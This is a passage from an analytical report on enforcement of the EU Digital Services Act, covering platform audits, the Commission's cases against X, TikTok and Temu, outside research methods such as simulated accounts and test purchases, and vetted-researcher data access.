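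Auditors typically read documents, interviewed staff and checked a sample of the published figures against the company's internal data. Few of them systematically compared those figures with the DSA Transparency Database, a public EU database where platforms must submit their reasons for each moderation decision. If a platform reports two million removals but the database has entries for only one million, at least one of those totals is wrong.

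The platforms supply the database's contents, so it is not strictly outside evidence. But it is free and public, and auditors can use it without having to judge whether an unknown researcher is reliable. Few auditors used it, which suggests that doubts about the quality of outside research only partly explain why they looked so little beyond the company's files.

### Why auditors stop when the Commission investigates

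In the first round, auditors gave no conclusion on 53 duties because the Commission was investigating: nineteen at AliExpress, fourteen each at Facebook and Instagram, and six at TikTok. They were following a position paper by the European Contact Group, an industry body to which EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO belong. EY's statement on Facebook and BDO's *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) set out much the same argument:

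1. The Commission has opened proceedings on a duty, which indicates that the company may not be complying with it.
2. The Commission may therefore hold important evidence against the company that the auditor has not seen.
3. The auditor cannot obtain this evidence, and the company is not to blame for that.
4. Without it, the auditor cannot identify all the relevant risks or design suitable tests.
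5. The auditor therefore lacks the evidence for a conclusion with reasonable assurance, and gives none.

Holznagel replies that Article 37 tells auditors to assess compliance and makes no explicit exception for duties under investigation. In his view, an auditor still has to find out what it can, even if someone else may one day know better. He also considers three defences the auditors might have raised. Sensitive information can justify redacting the public report, but not skipping the audit. A lack of cooperation could be a good reason for not completing an assessment, but EY wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully. The right against self-incrimination is very limited for companies, and no auditor invoked it.

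Article 37(5) of the DSA gives the auditors some support, because it sets out what the report must contain if an auditor was "unable" to audit something or reach an opinion. But the second step of their argument would prevent any auditor from ever reaching a conclusion, because someone outside the company, whether a researcher, a former employee or a newspaper, may always hold evidence that the auditor has not seen. An opinion with reasonable assurance can turn out to be wrong, and the auditor can say so. In its audit of X, FTI stated that its findings were "without prejudice" to any proceedings by the Commission, and then gave its conclusions.

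The argument also conflicts with the logic of the audit regulation if, as Holznagel thinks, an official investigation gives rise to reasonable doubts. The investigation would then be a reason for further testing, but the auditors used it to justify doing none.

BDO wrote that it had not obtained enough documentation of the reasons for the Commission's proceedings. This explanation was weaker for some duties than for others. Since July 2024, X had held the Commission's detailed preliminary findings on the design of its "verified" badges, its advertising archive and data access for researchers. BDO could have asked X for them, though confidentiality rules may have limited what X could hand over. The Commission had not issued preliminary findings against X on systemic risks, so BDO had much less material to work from on that subject.

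### X changes its auditor

X did not carry out FTI's recommendations on Articles 34 and 35. In its reply to the 2024 audit, according to Albert, it cited the Commission's ongoing investigation, uncertainty about what the law required, and the risk that FTI's findings would conflict with the Commission's eventual decision. It then hired BDO for the second round.

BDO audited X against 75 requirements and reached a positive conclusion, with or without comments, on 51. For another 14, no relevant case had come up during the period, so BDO assessed only the design of X's processes. It gave no conclusion on the remaining ten, including those on systemic risks. Because of these ten, its overall opinion was "Negative (Qualified)", although it had not found X in breach of anything. BDO wrote that the opinion would otherwise have been "positive with comments".

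Zornetta's table lists nine negative conclusions for X a year earlier, three of them on transparency reporting. X may have improved its reports in the meantime, or BDO may have been less strict. The audits can't be compared on systemic risks, because BDO neither confirmed nor contradicted FTI's findings.

The timing and result of X's change of auditor fit Albert's view that X was avoiding FTI's recommendations, but X may have had other reasons, and many audit rules encourage companies to rotate auditors. AliExpress was the only other service from the first round to change auditors. It had used KPMG, and the later audit that Zornetta cites is by FTI, so AliExpress seems to have moved towards the less deferential firm.

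### How the Commission used an outside study of X

The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaching three transparency duties, including the duty to keep a searchable public archive of advertisements until a year after they last appeared. X cited the independent audit's conclusions in its defence, but the Commission still found a breach. The *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) relies partly on the Commission's own technical tests and partly on a study by Paul Bouchaud, a researcher at the French institute ISC-PIF.

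Bouchaud started with 31,362 advertisements that X had shown to 151 users in France between September 2023 and April 2024. The archive was so hard to search that he could not look them all up, so he checked two smaller sets.

The first set contained 12,175 advertisements from twenty of the largest advertisers. One advertiser did not appear in the archive's results, so he excluded its advertisements, leaving 11,045. He found 5,768 of these, or 52 percent. Including the missing advertiser would have lowered the figure to 47 percent. The second set was a random sample of 250 advertisements, and he found 58 percent of them in the archive. Sampling error could move this result by about six percentage points either way, which still leaves at least a third of the advertisements missing.

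The archive should contain every advertisement, whoever saw it, so it matters little here that the 151 users may not be typical of everyone on X in France. X objected that a Mozilla Foundation study confirmed the archive's accuracy. The Commission gave more weight to Bouchaud's study because of its method and its large sample.

The study is dated 8 May 2024, during FTI's audit, which ran from March to August. If it was available to FTI then, evidence of this kind could have led an auditor to take a few hundred advertisements from X's internal records and look for them in the archive. BDO, auditing the following year, gave no conclusion on the archive.

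The case is not over. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reported that the Commission approved X's plan for complying with the law in July 2026. Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reported that the US government has announced it will support the attempt to overturn the fine. Even so, X now has about 180 pages of the Commission's reasoning on these three duties. Future auditors can ask X for those pages, and will find it harder to claim that they do not know the Commission's objections.

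### FTI and Pornhub

Pornhub defends its refusal to check ages across the site by arguing that checks would push people towards less safe sites and create privacy risks for adult users. Scott and Jahangir report that Pornhub's auditor, FTI, rejected this argument in 2026, when it rated the site non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second time. Unlike X, Pornhub had kept its auditor after the first negative finding.

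FTI had a firmer basis here than with X in 2024, because the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025. Auditors have to take these guidelines into account, and most companies now compare their own measures with them.

Pornhub's argument also rests partly on a factual claim, that people move to less safe sites when a large one asks for proof of age. Researchers can test this, for instance by comparing traffic before and after a country introduces age checks. An auditor could use that research to judge the company's excuse, and it might support Pornhub on that point.

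### The auditors' defence

The accounting firms can reasonably argue that the task is unusually hard. The law is new, and terms such as "effective" mitigation have no settled benchmarks. The European Contact Group complained about this lack of guidance before the rules were final. Reasonable assurance also requires an auditor to state positively that a company complies, and Zornetta notes that such a high standard has rarely been applied to anything as hard to quantify as a company's handling of social risks. BDO warns in its report on X that different but equally acceptable measurement methods can produce materially different results.

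KPMG's reviews are fairly favourable about how the firms have coped. KPMG (2025) found that the first-round reports had a generally consistent structure, and its later review shows the rise in positive conclusions. KPMG also acknowledges that the Commission's investigations constrained the overall results. However, KPMG audits several of these platforms, so it is partly reviewing its own work, and a consistent structure is little evidence of how thoroughly anyone tested the services.

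Albert thinks that auditors fear legal or professional trouble if they approve something that the Commission later condemns. The firms' contracts and disclaimers suggest that they are indeed cautious. EY and Meta agreed that EY would not give opinions on how to interpret the law, and BDO accepts no responsibility for its report to anyone except X, unless it has agreed otherwise in writing.

These are good reasons for an auditor to hesitate before declaring that Facebook has done enough to protect elections, but much weaker reasons for not checking whether a setting on Facebook stays switched on, or whether an advertisement that X showed last month is in its archive. The auditor needs no new benchmark to check these things, and outsiders had already reported where to look.

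## What tests by outside researchers can show

Researchers who cannot see a platform's internal records can still study it from outside by opening accounts and recording what appears, asking users for copies of their feeds, collecting public posts and advertisements, surveying people, or ordering goods from a marketplace. These methods answer different questions. For example, researchers who set up a TikTok account for an invented fifteen-year-old can learn how the recommender system responds to a child who watches diet videos, but not how many children watch them.

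### Five methods and their limits

A *simulated-account test* shows how a platform responds to a particular kind of behaviour. Researchers create accounts, give each one an age, a country and an interest, and program it to follow a script, such as watching every diet video to the end and skipping everything else. They record all the videos the platform recommends. At the same time, they run a second group of accounts that differs in only one respect, such as the stated age. If the feeds of the two groups differ more than the feeds of identical accounts do, the stated age probably caused the difference. Because the researchers wrote the script, the result does not show how often real users have the same experience.

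*Data donation* shows what real people saw. Volunteers install a browser extension that records their feed, or request a copy of their data from the platform and give it to the researchers. The researchers remove personal details, classify the material, and compare it between donors, for the same donors over time, or with what the company has published. Bouchaud's study of X's advertising archive used this kind of material.

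It hardly mattered which users took part in that study, since the archive should be complete. But the same data could give a misleading estimate of how many gambling advertisements the average French user sees, because people who volunteer for research may use the service differently from everyone else. Donated data is also weak evidence of why users see particular content. A girl's feed may be full of diet videos because she searched for them, or because the platform started recommending them after she paused on one.

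Collecting *public posts and advertisements* shows what anyone could find on a service. Researchers choose posts by search term, account or date and download them from the platform's pages or through its API (an interface that lets programs request data). They can compare the results with those from another platform, an earlier month or an official record. A thousand public posts praising fasting show that the platform hosts such posts, but not how many people saw them or whether the recommender system promoted them.

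*User surveys* can record what people understood and felt, which the other methods miss. Meßmer and Degeling proposed breaking systemic risks into scenarios, and they list surveys as one way to test a scenario. Researchers ask a sample of people about recent, specific events, such as whether they pressed "not interested" on a video in the past week and whether similar videos came back. They then compare age groups, users of different services, or the same people at different times. But people misremember what they saw. Teenagers who are already unhappy may also watch more sad videos, so a survey that links the two does not show that the platform caused the unhappiness.

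*Test purchases*, also called mystery shopping, show whether goods on a marketplace comply with the law. Testers choose products, buy them as ordinary customers would, and have a laboratory check each item against the legal limit. To find out whether one marketplace is worse than others, they must also buy the same kinds of goods elsewhere. A failed test is strong evidence about that item, but the failure rate among the items bought estimates the rate among everything on sale only if the testers chose the items at random.

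### A test of advertising to minors on TikTok

Article 28(2) of the DSA bars platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling to anyone they know "with reasonable certainty" to be a minor. Profiling means using personal data automatically to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as their interests. Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) tested whether TikTok complies in *The DSA's Blind Spot*. Several of them had earlier examined how auditors checked compliance with this duty, and had recommended simulated accounts as a better method.

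The result depends on what counts as an advertisement. The DSA defines it as a message that a platform is paid to promote. This covers a clip that a cosmetics brand pays TikTok to show, but not a video in which the brand pays an influencer to praise its mascara, because TikTok receives nothing for promoting it. The researchers called the first kind *formal ads*. They divided the second kind into *disclosed ads*, which the creator had labelled with TikTok's own tool, and *undisclosed ads*, which should have had a label but did not.

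The researchers set up four pairs of TikTok accounts. Each pair had one user aged 16 or 17 and one aged 20 or 21, with the same gender and the same interest (beauty, fitness, gaming or politics). The researchers connected through Germany and used all eight accounts on TikTok's website in a desktop browser. The only sign of a user's age was the date of birth entered at registration.

The experiment ran in December 2025, in these steps:

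1. On the first day, each account searched for its subject. An AI language model, GPT-4.1, read the descriptions of the videos and judged which ones matched. The account watched those to the end, liked them and saved them, until it had watched 25 or considered 51.
2. For the next ten days, each account scrolled through the "For You" feed for an hour a day, with both members of a pair running at the same time. It watched, liked and saved matching videos and skipped the rest.
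3. A second AI model then looked at three frames from every recommended video and classified the kind of advertisement, if any, and its subject.
4. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the classifications by hand. On 113 videos, they agreed with the model about the kind of advertisement in 90 and 88 percent of cases respectively.

The researchers dropped the politics pair, whose feeds had filled with AI-generated satire and Pakistani political disputes that the model often misclassified. The other six accounts received 7,095 videos, of which 1,346 contained advertising of some kind.

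An account interested in fitness will see some fitness advertising by chance, so the researchers needed a baseline. They defined the *profiling effect* as follows:

profiling effect = share of the account's ads that match its interest − share of ads on that subject among accounts of the same age group with other interests

Of the 148 disclosed and undisclosed ads shown to the 16-year-old interested in beauty, 136 (91.9 percent) were about beauty. Of the 89 shown to the other two minors, 5 (5.6 percent) were. The profiling effect is the difference between these percentages, 86.3 percentage points.

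| Account | Formal ads | Formal ads matching the interest | Disclosed and undisclosed ads | Those matching the interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, age 16 | 21 | 1 (5%) | 148 | 136 (92%) |
| Beauty, age 21 | 6 | 2 (33%) | 240 | 154 (64%) |
| Fitness, age 17 | 0 | none | 45 | 40 (89%) |
| Fitness, age 20 | 301 | 58 (19%) | 233 | 214 (92%) |
| Gaming, age 16 | 7 | 3 (43%) | 44 | 41 (93%) |
| Gaming, age 21 | 208 | 49 (24%) | 93 | 82 (88%) |

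Formal ads made up about 1 percent of the videos TikTok recommended to the three minors and 11 percent of those it recommended to the three adults. The researchers found no consistent profiling in the minors' formal ads and concluded that TikTok complies with Article 28(2).

The first half of that result is much stronger than the second. The minors saw only 28 formal ads between them, too few to rule out profiling. The gaming account had a profiling effect of 33 points, which is marked as statistically significant in the paper's table, although the researchers rightly discount it in the text because it is based on so few ads. The significance test they used is unreliable for such small numbers. In an exact test on the same counts, a match at least this good would occur by chance about 8 percent of the time, above the usual 5 percent limit. An auditor could settle the matter by running many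 more accounts, or by asking TikTok which data its advertising system uses for users under 18.

The disclosed and undisclosed ads gave a much clearer result. Among minors, 217 of 237 matched the account's interest, and creators had labelled only 14 of the 237. The profiling effect for these ads was 84 to 93 points for minors and 60 to 87 for adults, a fairly small difference. The researchers stress that the effect was five to eight times as large for minors, but that figure compares minors' disclosed and undisclosed ads with adults' formal ads, so the type of advertising differs as well as the age group.

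TikTok's recommender system therefore probably shows a girl who watches beauty videos more beauty videos, many of which happen to promote products, rather than singling out minors for this material. The baseline cannot separate the two explanations, because the accounts with other interests also received fewer ordinary beauty videos. This makes little difference to the researchers' main argument, since minors receive commercial videos chosen to suit their interests either way.

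None of this breaches Article 28(2), because the videos are not advertisements in the DSA's sense. The missing labels don't breach Article 26(2) either, because it only requires the platform to give creators a way to declare commercial content. The researchers want the EU to widen the definition of advertisement and to make platforms find and correct missing labels. Under current law, the result is more relevant to TikTok's risk assessment, which must cover harm to minors from the whole service. An auditor could ask whether TikTok has assessed how undisclosed commercial content affects minors, and what it found.

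### Samples and what they represent

Studies like this one use *samples*, small selections from a larger *population*, to draw conclusions about the whole. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) examines how auditors and companies could draw samples to check systemic risks. A sample is *representative* if it accurately reflects the population, so researchers must first say which population they mean. For example, all videos on TikTok, all videos that German teenagers see, and all videos with a certain hashtag are different populations.

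The simplest way to get a representative sample is to draw items at random, giving each the same chance of selection. Outsiders can rarely do this because they have no complete list to draw from. They often choose posts by hashtag instead, but Sekwenz and colleagues warn that this may miss parts of a conversation. For instance, people who post about extreme dieting may avoid the obvious words to escape moderation. Data from a platform's API can also have biases that outside researchers cannot detect.

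Sekwenz and colleagues distinguish samples of what people upload, taken before the platform moderates it, from samples of what remains afterwards. Outside researchers normally get only the second kind. Suppose users upload 100,000 illegal posts to one platform, which removes 95,000 of them, and 10,000 to another, which removes 5,000. Both platforms then have 5,000 illegal posts left, so they look equally effective at moderation to an outsider, though the first removed 95 percent and the second only half. An auditor with access to internal data can take both samples and see the difference.

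Even with that access, an auditor won't get a perfect sample. Sekwenz and colleagues point out that platforms themselves struggle to measure exactly how much of their content breaks the rules, partly because people disagree about what counts as a violation. They argue that no single sampling method suits every audit, and recommend choosing one for each risk and combining it with a legal analysis of the content.

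A large sample can also contain less information than its size suggests. The 7,095 videos in the TikTok experiment came from only six accounts, and videos in one feed resemble each other. Statisticians adjust for this with the *effective sample size*, which for groups of roughly equal size is:

effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here *n* is the number of videos, *m* the number per account, and *ρ* the share of total variation that comes from differences between accounts. With six accounts, *m* is about 1,182. If *ρ* were only 0.05, the 7,095 videos would provide about as much information about accounts in general as 118 independent ones. The significance tests in *The DSA's Blind Spot* treat the ads as independent, so they overstate how certain the results are. The main pattern is so strong, and so similar in all six accounts, that it would probably still be significant under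 a stricter test. Smaller differences, such as those between minors and adults with the same interest, might not be, since the study had only one account of each kind.

### Forty teenage accounts

Suppose researchers create forty accounts with a stated age of fourteen. On each one, they watch every video about sadness or self-harm to the end and skip the rest. Within an hour, most videos in each feed are about self-harm. On forty matching accounts where the researchers treat every subject alike, almost no self-harm videos appear.

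This is strong evidence about how the recommender system treats accounts that follow the script. If the chance of such a feed were below about 93 percent, all forty accounts would get one less than 5 percent of the time (0.93⁴⁰ ≈ 0.05). This assumes that the accounts are independent, which they may not be if they all ran from the same place on the same day. Even so, few people would think the result was an accident.

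This test provides almost no information about how many real teenagers get such a feed, because that depends on how many of them behave like the script. If the platform had two million teenage users and 1 percent of them watched in this way, about 20,000 would get a feed full of self-harm. If 10 percent did, about 200,000 would. The researchers cannot tell which is closer, though data donation could give them a rough idea, and the platform could count similar accounts in its own logs.

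The test also measures exposure rather than harm. Finding out whether that exposure causes harm requires studying real teenagers, because simulated accounts can't show how such feeds affect mental health.

The forty accounts are more useful for judging the company's risk assessment. Article 34 requires the company to examine whether its recommender system contributes to a risk, and the test shows that it can. If the assessment leaves out repeated recommendations of self-harm videos, the company has missed something that outsiders could find in an hour. If the assessment describes the problem and uses internal data to estimate how many minors are affected, the forty accounts may add nothing. In that case, the company may have assessed the risk well but still done too little about it, which would fall under Article 35.

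A test in June does not prove that a company's assessment from the previous August was careless, because the company may have changed the algorithm in between. To judge the assessment, the auditor would have to ask how the system worked in August and whether the company had tested it.

TikTok's actual risk assessment for 2025 falls between these cases. According to Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, the company acknowledges that "Concentrated Content", its name for repeated exposure to similar videos, may harm people's well-being even when every video follows its rules. It rates the wider category of "Online Engagement Risks" as likely and of medium to high severity, and as medium after accounting for its safeguards.

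Isola objects to the evidence for that lower rating. TikTok's main safeguard is *dispersion*, which breaks up runs of similar videos that its rules allow, but the evidence it cites is the removal of videos that its rules forbid. The number of removals therefore cannot show whether dispersion works. TikTok also reports how many people use its tools for controlling the feed, but not whether the tools change what they see. An auditor could find both gaps by reading the assessment, and simulated accounts would be a good way to start filling them.

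### The Commission's findings on TikTok's "rabbit holes"

A *rabbit hole* is a feed that narrows until a person sees one kind of video over and over. On 6 November 2026, the European Commission announced preliminary findings that TikTok had broken the DSA by failing to deal with rabbit holes. The findings concern both the risk assessment and the measures to reduce the risk, according to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*.

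Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that the Commission's investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. The investigators chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips, because they wanted to study the effect of repetition. They also obtained internal documents and data from TikTok. One official told journalists that the tests "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm".

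That remark supports the idea behind simulated accounts, that people can learn a lot about a recommender system from its output. But the investigators could also compare that output with the company's own files, something outside researchers usually cannot do. According to Martin, the Commission found that TikTok had identified some of the problems in its risk assessments but had not analysed them properly. The Commission could reach that conclusion without knowing how many teenagers had fallen into a rabbit hole.

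Outsiders could check the findings on TikTok's safeguards. Martin reports that, according to the Commission, refreshing the feed helps only briefly and the "not interested" button stops working after a while. Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) quotes the Commission's explanation that the algorithm "prioritises showing users content based on viewing time" over their request to see less of something. To test this, researchers could run two groups of accounts that watch the same kind of video and have only one group press the button.

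Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026) reports that TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate". TikTok may now examine the evidence and reply, but outsiders can't judge the dispute as easily because the Commission keeps its test methods secret so that platforms cannot prepare for them. Solarova and colleagues, by contrast, published the code for their analysis and offer their data to other researchers on request. Researchers had used similar methods for years, but officials attributed the findings to the Commission's own investigation, so the case does not show that academic studies influenced it.

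TikTok may also have much better evidence than anyone outside it. Martin cites a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review, which described a control group of about 10 percent of users who did not receive design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. If the account is correct, TikTok could compare millions of real people with and without the safeguards. An auditor who knows about such a group should ask for the results before paying anyone to set up forty test accounts.

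### Test purchases on Temu

In May 2026 the European Commission fined the marketplace Temu €200 million because Temu's 2024 risk assessment had underestimated how often people in the EU encounter illegal products. An independent testing organisation had bought goods on Temu for the Commission. According to the Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), a "very high percentage" of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests. Many of the baby toys contained chemicals above the legal limits or had parts that could come off and choke a child.

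The Commission's press release does not give the percentages or say how the testers chose the products, which can greatly affect the results. Suppose a marketplace has 1,000 listings for chargers, of which 50 account for 90 percent of sales. If 10 percent of the popular chargers and 60 percent of the others are unsafe, about 57 percent of the chargers in a random sample of listings will be unsafe, but only 15 percent of the chargers people buy will be. Both figures are correct, but the second is closer to what a customer experiences.

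Besides the purchases, the Commission used Temu's own reports and replies, information from third parties, and data from customs and market surveillance authorities, which had found high rates of illegal products in the same categories. Those authorities may focus on suspicious goods, so their figures could be too high for Temu as a whole. Still, when laboratory tests and official checks both find many illegal products, an assessment that treats the problem as small is difficult to defend.

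The Commission also criticised Temu for relying on general information about online shopping instead of specific evidence about its own service, "including public reports and testing". This supports Liesenfeld's argument that a company may fail in its duty of diligence if it ignores good outside research. Auditors can easily look up which organisations have tested products from the marketplace and check whether the company considered the results.

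One of those organisations was BEUC, which represents 45 consumer groups in 31 countries. Jahangir (2026), in *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine*, writes that BEUC's formal complaints in May 2024 helped trigger the Commission's investigation. In February 2025, BEUC published tests that found phthalates, chemicals linked to reproductive harm, in some toys from Temu at up to 240 times the legal limit. The Commission had already opened its proceedings, so these tests cannot have prompted them. Jahangir says only that the Commission's later findings echoed the test results.

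Testing a purchased charger can show that it is dangerous, but not why it reached a customer. Finding out whether the company failed to act on an earlier warning requires looking inside the company. The Commission's preliminary findings on Temu's safeguards, issued on 17 November 2026, dealt with such internal failures. The Brussels Times' *Temu faces monumental fines as EU flags weak safeguards for unsafe products* (2026) reports that Temu asks sellers for test reports on only a very small share of products and often does not check the reports. It also reports that Temu has classified toys and electronics as high-risk but does not prioritise them for physical checks, and has often failed to follow up on the results of its own spot checks.

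### How companies can object, and how researchers can reply

Companies can object that simulated accounts do not behave like people. In the TikTok experiment, each account had only one interest, and it watched, liked and saved every matching video. Few teenagers are so consistent. Most also use the app on a phone, while the experiment used the website. Solarova and colleagues accept that real adolescents have several overlapping interests, and that new accounts may not show how TikTok treats someone with a long history on the service.

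Researchers can reply that an experiment needs some artificial behaviour. If two paired accounts behaved as differently as two real teenagers, nobody could tell whether a difference in their feeds came from their ages. Researchers can also make the behaviour more realistic step by step, for example by having accounts linger on a video without liking it, and see when the effect disappears. A company that considers the script unrealistic can check how many real accounts resemble it. If the company has the logs and declines to check, its objection deserves much less weight.

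Whether a small sample is a problem depends on the claim. A few accounts are enough to show that something can happen, but not to estimate how often it happens, and they are especially weak evidence that it never does. The weakest conclusion in *The DSA's Blind Spot* is therefore that TikTok's formal ads to minors involve no profiling, a finding that favours the company.

Solarova and colleagues say larger tests are expensive and difficult because researchers must stop the platform from banning the accounts, pay for computers that analyse videos, and supervise the tests. They also keep the number of accounts low because simulated views and likes could affect the real service. They argue convincingly that the differences they found are too large for labelling errors to explain. They also believe the findings apply to other subjects and countries, but they cannot establish that from three subjects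 in one country, and they had to drop a fourth subject because its results were so hard to classify.

Finally, a company can say it has changed its service since the test. Temu made this objection to the fine, telling Jahangir's publication, Tech Policy Press, that the decision concerned its first assessment and "does not reflect the current state of our systems". Solarova and colleagues acknowledge that the results of such tests may be valid only briefly, and platforms constantly change their algorithms.

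However, the Commission had fined Temu for its 2024 assessment, and better systems in 2026 do not change how careful that assessment was. An auditor also examines a fixed period, so a test from that period remains relevant even if the company has since replaced the algorithm. To find out whether a result still holds, the researchers or the auditor can repeat the test, which is much easier if the researchers have published their script. If the harmful videos no longer appear, the auditor has some evidence that the company's changes worked.

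## Who gets access to platform data

Only a platform's own logs can show how many real teenagers get a feed full of self-harm videos. Since the end of October 2025, Article 40 of the DSA has let researchers apply for such records. Almost eleven months later, regulators had not approved any applications. Outside researchers therefore still depend mostly on public data, which some platforms have also made hard to get.

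### Four levels of access

Anyone can look at public posts, advertising archives, the DSA Transparency Database, and the companies' published risk assessments and audit reports. The reports are long and legalistic, so Tech Policy Press built a public library that lets people search them with an AI assistant. Scott and Jahangir used it for their review of the 2026 reports.

Researchers who need public data in bulk can apply directly to the company for it under Article 40(12). They need either an API or permission to *scrape*, which means collecting pages automatically with a program. The text of the law, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, requires researchers to be independent from commercial interests, disclose their funding, be able to protect the data, and ask for no more than their project needs. The research must also contribute to understanding systemic risks in the EU.

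Article 40(4) covers data that the public cannot see, and only vetted researchers can get it. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), or the *data access regulation* for short, gives examples such as what individual users saw and how they reacted, the data used to personalise recommendations, and the results of A/B tests. In an A/B test, a company tries two versions of a feature on different groups of users. If TikTok did keep a control group without its safeguards against repetitive feeds, as Bloomberg reported, vetted researchers could ask for the results.

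Auditors have the widest access of anyone outside the company except the Commission, but they may use it only for the audit and must keep what they learn confidential.

| | What anyone can see | Public data in bulk | Non-public data under Article 40(4) | Systems, premises and staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors | Yes | Yes, from the company as part of the audit | Not by this route, but they can ask the company for the same data | Yes |
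| Academics | Yes | Yes, if they meet the four conditions | Yes, if a national regulator approves the project | No |
| NGOs | Yes | Yes, if they meet the four conditions | Only if scientific research is their primary goal | No |
| Journalists | Yes | Unclear | Only if they also belong to a research organisation | No |

It is unclear whether journalists qualify for access because Article 40(12) uses the term "researchers" without defining it. A freelance reporter who studies election posts might well qualify. A newspaper that sells subscriptions would find it harder to show that it is independent of commercial interests.

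### How an application for non-public data works

In *If at first you don’t succeed*, the legal scholar Catalina Goanta and the computer scientist Anda Iamnitchi (2026) describe their failed application. With a third colleague, they wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams spread political content on TikTok during Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the Commission opened its online portal for applications.

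**Choosing the data.** Each company must publish a catalogue of the data it holds and suggest how researchers could access it. Researchers may also ask for data that the catalogue leaves out, but they have to guess that it exists. Bruns reports that Katrin Weller, in her keynote, called the catalogues underdeveloped and highly superficial. The Romanian election team asked for posts that TikTok's API did not reliably provide, records of user-reported content, data on videos reshared outside TikTok, and internal guidelines for enforcing TikTok's rules.

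Article 40(8) sets seven conditions for applicants. Four also apply to requests for public data. The other three require applicants to belong to a research organisation, study systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them, and commit to publishing their results free of charge. Applicants do not have to live in the EU. If they ask for personal data, they must also explain their legal basis for using it and show that they have assessed the risks to the people concerned.

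**Applying to a regulator.** Each EU country has a national regulator for the DSA, and the one in the country where the platform has its EU base decides on researchers' applications. For most very large platforms, that is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. Researchers can apply there directly or through the regulator in their own country, which gives a first opinion. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* encourages EU researchers to apply through their own country's regulator because the Irish regulator expects so many applications. Goanta and Iamnitchi applied through the Dutch regulator and assumed that Dutch administrative law would protect them, but the Dutch opinion was not binding and the whole procedure fell under Irish law.

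**The reasoned request.** The regulator has 80 working days to decide, and can take longer if it explains why. If it approves the project, it sends the company a *reasoned request*, an order that specifies the data, the dates and the conditions of access. If it rejects the project, it must give the applicants its reasons. The Irish regulator rejected the Romanian election team's application on 19 February 2026. The application met only two of the seven conditions, disclosure of funding and the purpose of the research. The five it failed included proving that the applicants worked at a research organisation and sufficiently explaining their independence. All three applicants worked at Dutch universities, but they had submitted documents in a language that the regulator does not accept.

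**The company's objections.** The company has 15 days to ask for changes, and can do so only on the grounds that it does not have access to the data or that sharing them would create significant weaknesses in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information. It must propose an alternative, and the regulator decides within another 15 days. A company that still disagrees can request mediation at its own expense, but the regulator may refuse to take part.

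The company might send researchers the data through an API, or let them analyse it in a *secure processing environment*, a closed system they cannot take the data out of. It must also provide the documents needed to understand the data, such as a list of what each code means. It may add its own rules on deleting data or ban standard software only if the reasoned request allows this.

These deadlines add up.

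| Step | Maximum time |
|---|---|
| Regulator decides on the application | 80 working days, unless extended |
| Company asks for changes | 15 days |
| Regulator decides on the changes | 15 days |
| Company requests mediation | 5 working days |
| Both sides agree on a mediator and start | 20 working days |
| Mediation | 40 working days |

This takes about 20 weeks without mediation and about 33 with it. Researchers who apply in early January could still be waiting for data in late August, just before auditors finish their reports. They would then have to analyse the data and write up the results, so their study could at best help with the following year's audit.

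Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves for much of what went wrong. They now regard an application as a legal procedure that a university must prepare with its lawyers, data protection officer and security staff, and they advise researchers not to apply before they are ready. This advice is sensible but favours large universities that can afford such a team. Small institutions may know more about a particular country or language, and if they do not apply, the risks they would have studied could go unexamined.

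### Applications and approvals so far

National regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most were for data from social media platforms, on subjects such as illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features. Brandstätter (2026), in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, quotes a Commission official as saying that no researcher had obtained access yet, but that the process was improving.

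By Bruns's account, Weller told her audience four months later, on 16 September 2026, that regulators review applications very closely, over several rounds, and had still approved none. No vetted researcher had therefore received a dataset.

The delays so far have come from the rules, from regulators with limited staff, and from applicants who did not know what the regulators wanted. No application has yet reached the stage at which a company can object, so it is too early to tell whether companies will cooperate once the first reasoned requests arrive.

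Researchers complained about the pace of data access even before the data access regulation existed. In *Regulating pressing systemic risks*, Halil, Kollnig and Tamò-Larrieux (2025) studied data access requests in 2024, a year with many elections, and concluded that the process was arguably too slow for such urgent risks.

### What counts as "data"

Neither the DSA nor the data access regulation defines "data". If a vetted researcher asks a platform for the instructions it gives its moderators on posts about eating disorders, it is unclear whether a twenty-page manual counts as data. In *Regulating a floating signifier*, Annabell (2026) argues that companies can take advantage of this gap. A *floating signifier* is a term whose meaning different groups compete to fix.

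Annabell compared the legal texts with the data catalogues and with ten replies to the Commission's consultation on the draft regulation. The catalogues and replies together covered 15 of the 25 services then designated. Booking.com and Amazon argued that "data" should mean only raw quantitative datasets, but X objected to giving access to raw data. Meta wanted assurance that companies would not have to create new data for researchers. In their catalogues, Meta and Google mostly listed datasets and APIs they already offered, while Zalando listed a much wider range, including A/B tests and documents on moderation.

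Annabell worries that counts and tables will become the default, which would disadvantage researchers who work with texts, images or interviews. This narrow reading of "data" would also hinder anyone checking a risk assessment. A table of removals shows how many posts a platform took down, but a researcher needs the moderation manual to see which posts moderators were told to leave up.

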